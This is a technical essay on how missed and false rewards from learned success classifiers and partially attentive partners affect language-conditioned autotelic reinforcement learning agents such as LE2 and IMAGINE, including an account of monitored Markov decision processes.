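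Missed rewards also make it harder to tell a good behaviour from a slightly better one. If one behaviour succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, and every success is rewarded, a standard statistical test needs about 380 trials of each to tell them apart reliably. If only 20% of successes are rewarded, the reward rates fall to 10% and 12%, and the test needs about 3,800 trials of each. A reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't run this test, but it has to learn from the same noisy rewards.

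Even random misses can change the best policy when something else competes with the reward. Suppose grasping carries an effort penalty of 0.3 and success gives a reward of 1. Grasping is worthwhile if success is always detected, but at 20% detection the average reward is only 0.2, so the agent does better by staying still. Random misses can also change the best policy if the episode ends at the first detected success and the classifier has an independent chance of detecting success at every step. A success that lasts one step then earns a reward 20% of the time, while one that lasts ten steps earns it 89% of the time, so the agent would prefer achievements that last.

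A trained classifier gives the same state the same answer every time, so its misses are effectively random only if they depend on things the agent can't choose, such as the size of the one chair in the scene.

### Systematic misses

When a scene contains more than one valid object, the same missed rewards affect which one the agent chooses. Suppose the goal is "grasp any furniture" and the classifier rejects every chair. The partner puts one piece of furniture in the scene and adds two random objects, so about 53% of scenes contain at least two pieces of furniture. Say a scene holds a chair, which the agent can grasp 95% of the time, and a lamp, which it can grasp 60% of the time. Only the lamp earns a reward, 0.6 per attempt on average, so the agent learns to go for the lamp. Its true success rate in such scenes drops from 95% to 60%, while the rate measured by the classifier rises from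 0% to 60%.

The agent picks the option with the highest d × s. Grasping the chair would have to earn its reward at least 63% of the time to compete with the lamp. The agent gets no penalty for grasping chairs and avoids them only because another option earns more reward. In a scene where the chair is the only furniture, no behaviour earns a reward, and what the agent does depends on what it has learned from other scenes and goals.

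Nobody has tested this with LE2 or IMAGINE, but *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* describes a related case. The researchers wrote 97 instructions for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game, and a simulated reward model rewarded the agent for following them in order. The instructions led over a conveyor belt and a ladder. An agent that had no instructions but earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations found a shorter route by jumping straight to a rope. The researchers worry that instruction rewards can confine an agent to the route an expert prefers. A partner who only ever names one way of succeeding could have the same effect. The evidence is only suggestive, because an agent with both the bonus and the instructions learned fastest.

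### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight relabelling should shorten the wait for a first reward, since an accidental success can train the policy for a goal the agent wasn't pursuing. But this only works if the classifier recognises the success.

Suppose one of IMAGINE's stored steps has the hand on a red chair, and the agent draws 40 candidate goals uniformly at random from the 192 training goals. Excluding the *go* goals, five of the 192 are true of this step, and the chance of drawing at least one of them is 69%. If the classifier accepts only "grasp red chair", the chance of drawing a rewarded goal falls to 21%. IMAGINE aims for batches in which half the steps have a reward, so when it finds none for this step, it fills that half with other goals. If the same step comes up under "grasp any chair", the policy trains on it with a reward of 0.

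The damage is partly reversible because IMAGINE computes rewards when it replays a step. If the classifier later learns to accept chairs, the stored chair steps it had missed will count as successes the next time they are replayed. The ScienceWorld agent of Teodorescu and colleagues instead stores each reward when it collects the step. Storing rewards is harmless there because they come from a text match, but with a learned classifier, early misses would stay in memory after the classifier had improved.

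### Choosing which goal to practise

An agent that picks its goals evenly, as IMAGINE does, wastes practice on goals that give no reward, but the missed rewards don't change how much it practices each goal. Missed rewards can mislead an agent that chooses goals by its own results, and the effect depends on the rule it uses to choose them.

LE2 favours target goals that tend to produce rare achievements. For each goal i, Lair and colleagues multiply the probability that the agent hears about i, while aiming at some target, by the inverse of the number of times it has heard about i before. They add these products up to get the target's value. Omission has surprisingly little effect on this. Let s be the chance of achieving i while aiming at the target, A the number of past achievements of i, and e the partner's mention rate for i. Then

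(e × s) × 1/(e × A) = s/A.

The mention rate cancels if it stays constant, so a partner who mentions some goals less than others doesn't bias the choice on average. But if the partner stops commenting on familiar achievements, the recent probability falls faster than the old count, and the agent undervalues targets that lead to those achievements.

LE2 uses another rule to choose which goals to replay. It regularly tests itself without exploration noise, records its success rate on each goal, and favors goals where that rate is changing in either direction. The size of the change is called absolute learning progress. If the classifier judges the tests and detects 20% of successes, an improvement of 20 percentage points on a goal is recorded as 4 points. That goal would get about a fifth of the preference given to a fully detected goal with the same improvement. A goal whose successes are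 never detected shows no progress, even if the agent is improving on it.

Rebalancing can make a goal's reward vanish as the agent masters it. The agent's measured success rate then collapses although its skill hasn't changed. Absolute learning progress rises, as it would if the agent were forgetting the goal, so the agent replays the goal more for a while. Once the rate stays at zero, learning progress falls and the agent replays the goal less. LE2 divides 20% of its replay choices evenly among all goals, so a goal that seems stagnant still gets about a fifth of the share it would get if all choices were divided evenly.

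Teodorescu and colleagues give most weight to goals that the agent achieves about half the time, on the theory that easier ones have little left to teach and harder ones are still out of reach. Missed rewards can put a goal in the wrong group:

| Real success rate | Detection rate | Measured success rate | How the goal looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 95% | Mastered |
| 95% | 50% | 48% | Ideal for practice |
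| 50% | 100% | 50% | Ideal for practice |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | Out of reach |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | Out of reach |

Choosing goals this way helped when the measurements were right. The ScienceWorld agent that did so averaged 87 over ten runs, while one that explored in the same way but sampled goals evenly averaged 78. The gap was larger on the hard goals (76 against 55), but those scores varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. Teodorescu and colleagues also tried weighting goals by competence during replay, which made hardly any difference. A wrong estimate of competence might therefore do more harm when the agent chooses what to attempt than when it chooses what to replay.

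### Discovering new goals

Omission can also prevent an achievement from becoming a goal. LE2 and IMAGINE add a goal only when the partner says it, so the waiting-time calculation applies here too. If an achievement happens by accident in 1% of episodes and the partner mentions it 20% of the time, it takes an average of 500 episodes to become a goal.

These delays add up when one achievement depends on another. LE2's arm needs the magnetic stick to pick up the magnet. If the agent grasps the stick by accident in 1% of episodes, and grasps the magnet in 1% of episodes once it is practising with the stick, it discovers both goals after about 200 episodes with a complete partner and 1,000 with a partner who mentions one achievement in five. These totals leave out the time it needs to learn to use the stick. With five such steps, they would be 500 and 2,500.

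Early delays may matter more than the average suggests. Teodorescu and colleagues attribute the large differences between their runs to compounding discoveries, because an agent that happens on the easiest goals early has a large advantage. Their basic agent averaged 51 on the hard goals with a standard deviation of 48, roughly what one would expect if about half the runs had mastered these goals and the rest had learned none. A partner who is slow to mention the easy goals could therefore keep an agent from learning the hard ones.

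They describe several ways an agent can find new things, and a missed success affects each one differently:

- **Relabelled failures.** The agent misses its goal but achieves something else. It benefits only if the partner names that achievement.
- **Random variation in its actions.** The agent still reaches new states, but can't turn them into goals until it has a name for them.
- **Exploring from a goal it has reached.** In ScienceWorld, the agent takes five random actions once it reaches its goal or runs out of time. If its classifier doesn't notice that it has arrived, exploration starts late, and the agent may have wandered off by then.
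- **Imagining goals.** The agent recombines sentences it knows, so it can try things the partner has never mentioned.

IMAGINE can make up for many of the partner's omissions by imagining new goals from words it has heard. Colas and colleagues report that it can produce 56 of the 64 goals that the partner never says. The other eight all contain the word "flower", which the agent has never heard and so can't use. The classifier also generalises poorly to these eight goals, so the agent couldn't learn them even if somebody gave it those goals.

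Hearing a sentence can even hurt the agent. While "grasp any chair" is only an imagined goal, it has no labels, and the classifier may judge it correctly from its words. If the partner then starts to mention it, but only one time in five when the agent achieves it, the wrong labels could teach the classifier to withhold a reward it had been giving correctly. Nobody has measured this effect.

### True and learned rewards in LE2

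The comparison by Lair and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much an imperfect reward hurts an agent of this kind. LE2 learned the easier half of the 51 goals about as fast as an agent trained on the true reward, but was slower on the harder ones. Lair and colleagues tested both agents every 600 episodes on all the goals, including any the agents had not yet discovered, and scored the tests with the true reward.

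The partner in this experiment left nothing out of its descriptions, so omissions caused none of the gap. Even with correct labels, a classifier is poor at first on a newly discovered goal, because it has few examples and most are failures. Lair and colleagues warn that the agent "could get stuck" if the classifier doesn't improve quickly on new goals. In one run, the classifier's score on "move the magnet to the bottom right area" rose before the agent's success at that goal did.

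The average over all the data hid these weak goals. Precision (the share of "achieved" predictions that were right) and recall (the share of successes that the classifier accepted) looked nearly perfect from the start when calculated over all goals together. When calculated for each goal separately and then averaged, they took about 80,000 episodes to become nearly perfect. A partner who leaves things out would lengthen this delay, which occurs even with perfect descriptions, and would lengthen it most for the goals with the fewest examples.

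Agents can also learn from a reward that stays imperfect. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on a vision-language model's judgments also improved on the true reward. There was a systematic gap between the two rewards, but the true reward didn't fall as the model's reward rose. Such a gap can come from missed successes or false ones, which do different kinds of harm.

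### Missed rewards compared with false ones

Current models sometimes reward failures or give successes too little reward. Lee and colleagues warn that the first mistake can reinforce the wrong behaviour and the second can weaken the learning signal. As an example of the second, they describe how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robots, gave a robot 2 out of 5 for a drawer it had pulled open.

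*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested missed rewards and false rewards separately. The researchers built an error-free reward model using the game's internal state, then added one kind of error at a time. One version left out x% of the rewards for reaching a subgoal. The other rewarded every subgoal correctly but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The agent with false rewards did worse than the agent with missed rewards.

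This comparison favours the missed rewards, because x% of the map can be many more places than x% of the subgoals. On a map with 1,000 places and ten subgoals worth 1 each, at x = 20, the first version removes two rewards, worth 2 in total. The second adds 200 false rewards worth 20 in total, twice the value of all the real rewards.

A second experiment, on three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, shows more clearly when each error matters. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, and some also earned the bonus for unfamiliar situations. The speed score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so higher means faster learning.

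| Bonus for unfamiliar situations | Instruction reward | Speed score | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | all failed | 0% |
| No | Correct | 0.287 | 100% |
| Yes | None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Yes | Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Yes | Also pays a little near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Yes | Pays for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the third row, the agent gets no instruction reward at all. The researchers treat this as the extreme case of missed rewards and conclude that false rewards do more harm than missed rewards. That conclusion is right when the agent gets the bonus. The agent in the fifth row sometimes earned rewards for falling off a cliff because it landed near enough to a target. The agent in the last row kept going to the door for the final instruction without having fetched the key.

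But the agent in the first row also missed every instruction reward, and it never reached the exit. LE2 and IMAGINE, which also have no second reward, are closer to this row, although total failure on one goal wouldn't stop them from learning the rest.

The paper's theoretical argument depends on a second reward in the same way. The instruction reward serves as an estimate h of how much reward the agent can still earn from a state. Apart from a constant factor, the bound on the resulting error is the sum of two terms. The first adds up how far h falls short of the true value along the best policy's path, and the second adds up how far h exceeds the attainable value along the agent's own path. If h never exceeds the attainable value, the second term can't be positive. If h is too high in some states, the agent can change its path to visit them more often, which can increase the second term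 further.

The first term still grows when h misses successes, so misses still do some harm. The argument also takes the true value from the game's own reward, which an autotelic agent doesn't have. The researchers say that their tasks, with very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may overstate the harm of false rewards, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration. Early false positives seem to have helped AGILE in this way.

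For an agent with a partner, missed rewards could instead be the more harmful error, because the agent's own behaviour affects which errors get corrected. If the classifier wrongly rewards grasping a sofa as "grasp any chair", the agent grasps more sofas. The partner doesn't call them chairs, so the complement rule correctly labels them 0, and the false reward should disappear. If the classifier wrongly rejects small chairs, the agent grasps fewer of them, so the partner has fewer occasions to mention one and the wrong labels stay in the majority. No experiment has compared the two errors in an agent whose classifier keeps learning from a partner.

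*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* proposes a remedy that deliberately accepts more missed rewards. It rewards the agent once, only when the match between behaviour and instruction exceeds a high threshold, and subtracts the frequency with which that instruction has been rewarded. This tripled one agent's score on a grid-world navigation task, from 12.4 to 37.5. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, adding the subtraction to the threshold lowered the same agent's score from 10.7 to 7.95. The researchers explain that a Crafter player has to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive, and that the subtraction penalised the repetition. This is the nearest experimental evidence for the effect of a partner who tires of mentioning familiar achievements, since that would also shrink the reward as the agent repeated them.

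### Treating the reward as unobserved

All of these agents treat a missed reward as 0, meaning the agent did not succeed. An agent could instead record that it doesn't know whether it succeeded. Monitored Markov decision processes formalise this. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a monitor that sometimes hides the reward from the agent. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) writes a hidden reward as ⊥, for "unobservable reward". This differs from a task with rare rewards, where the agent still sees every 0 and can learn from it.

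*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who provides the reward and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees the reward, but the task is the same, since the supervisor would have given the same rewards had she stayed. This example fits a partner who is sometimes absent, because the agent can mark the episodes she missed as unobserved (⊥).

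A partner who is present but leaves things out is harder to model, because a monitor marks a missing reward as missing and a partner doesn't. The agent has to decide which of her silences mean 0 and which mean ⊥. In the earlier example, the agent held a chair in 100 of 1,000 episodes and the partner said "grasp any chair" after 20 of them. If the agent treats every silence as 0, it averages over all 100 episodes and estimates the value of holding a chair as 0.2. If it treats every silence as ⊥, it averages over only the 20 observed rewards and gets the correct value, 1. But it then has no observed reward in the other 900 episodes, so it has no evidence that holding a cat is a failure.

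The agent therefore needs a rule for rewards it has never seen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which the agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never see, which could be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. A pessimistic agent assumes it is a snake and stops going left after enough attempts, even if the treasure is there. With the partner, this rule gives a reward of 1 for holding a chair, because she has confirmed it at least once, and 0 for holding a cat, because she never has. Both rewards are correct if her mention rate is constant.

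The rule fails where the partner's omissions are systematic. If she never mentions small chairs, the pessimistic agent gives them a reward of 0, as the complement rule does. A neural network might extend the reward from large chairs to small ones, since its data doesn't label small ones as failures, but it might extend the reward to sofas for the same reason. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies reward models that generalise in this way, because requiring the agent to observe the reward for every state and action would limit where the approach can be used.

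The simplest option is to leave a step out of the policy's training on a goal when its reward for that goal is unknown. The agent can still use the step for other goals and to learn how the world responds to its actions. IMAGINE gives some evidence that no training can be better than training on false zeros. Its policy did well on several kinds of held-back goal, such as "grasp any animal", before practising them, because it had learned the words from other goals. Its behaviour towards plants later changed, which shows that the classifier's rewards can override what the policy carries over from other goals. Those rewards were right, but false zeros could override correct behaviour in the same way.

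Marking rewards as unobserved also gives the agent a reason to seek them out. In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, an agent can press a button to turn on a monitor that makes rewards visible, but it is penalized while the monitor is on. The agent has to press the button to find out where the reward is. Once it knows, the best policy is to collect the reward without pressing the button. The monitor can also be a person whom the agent can ask for the reward, with a penalty for asking. By the same reasoning, an agent whose partner is only sometimes present could practise goals it is unsure about while she is watching and familiar ones while she is away.

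*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem hopeless if the agent can never observe the rewards, because any policy could then be the best one. A goal is hopeless in this sense if the partner never confirms it in any state and the agent can neither learn its words from other goals nor ask about it.
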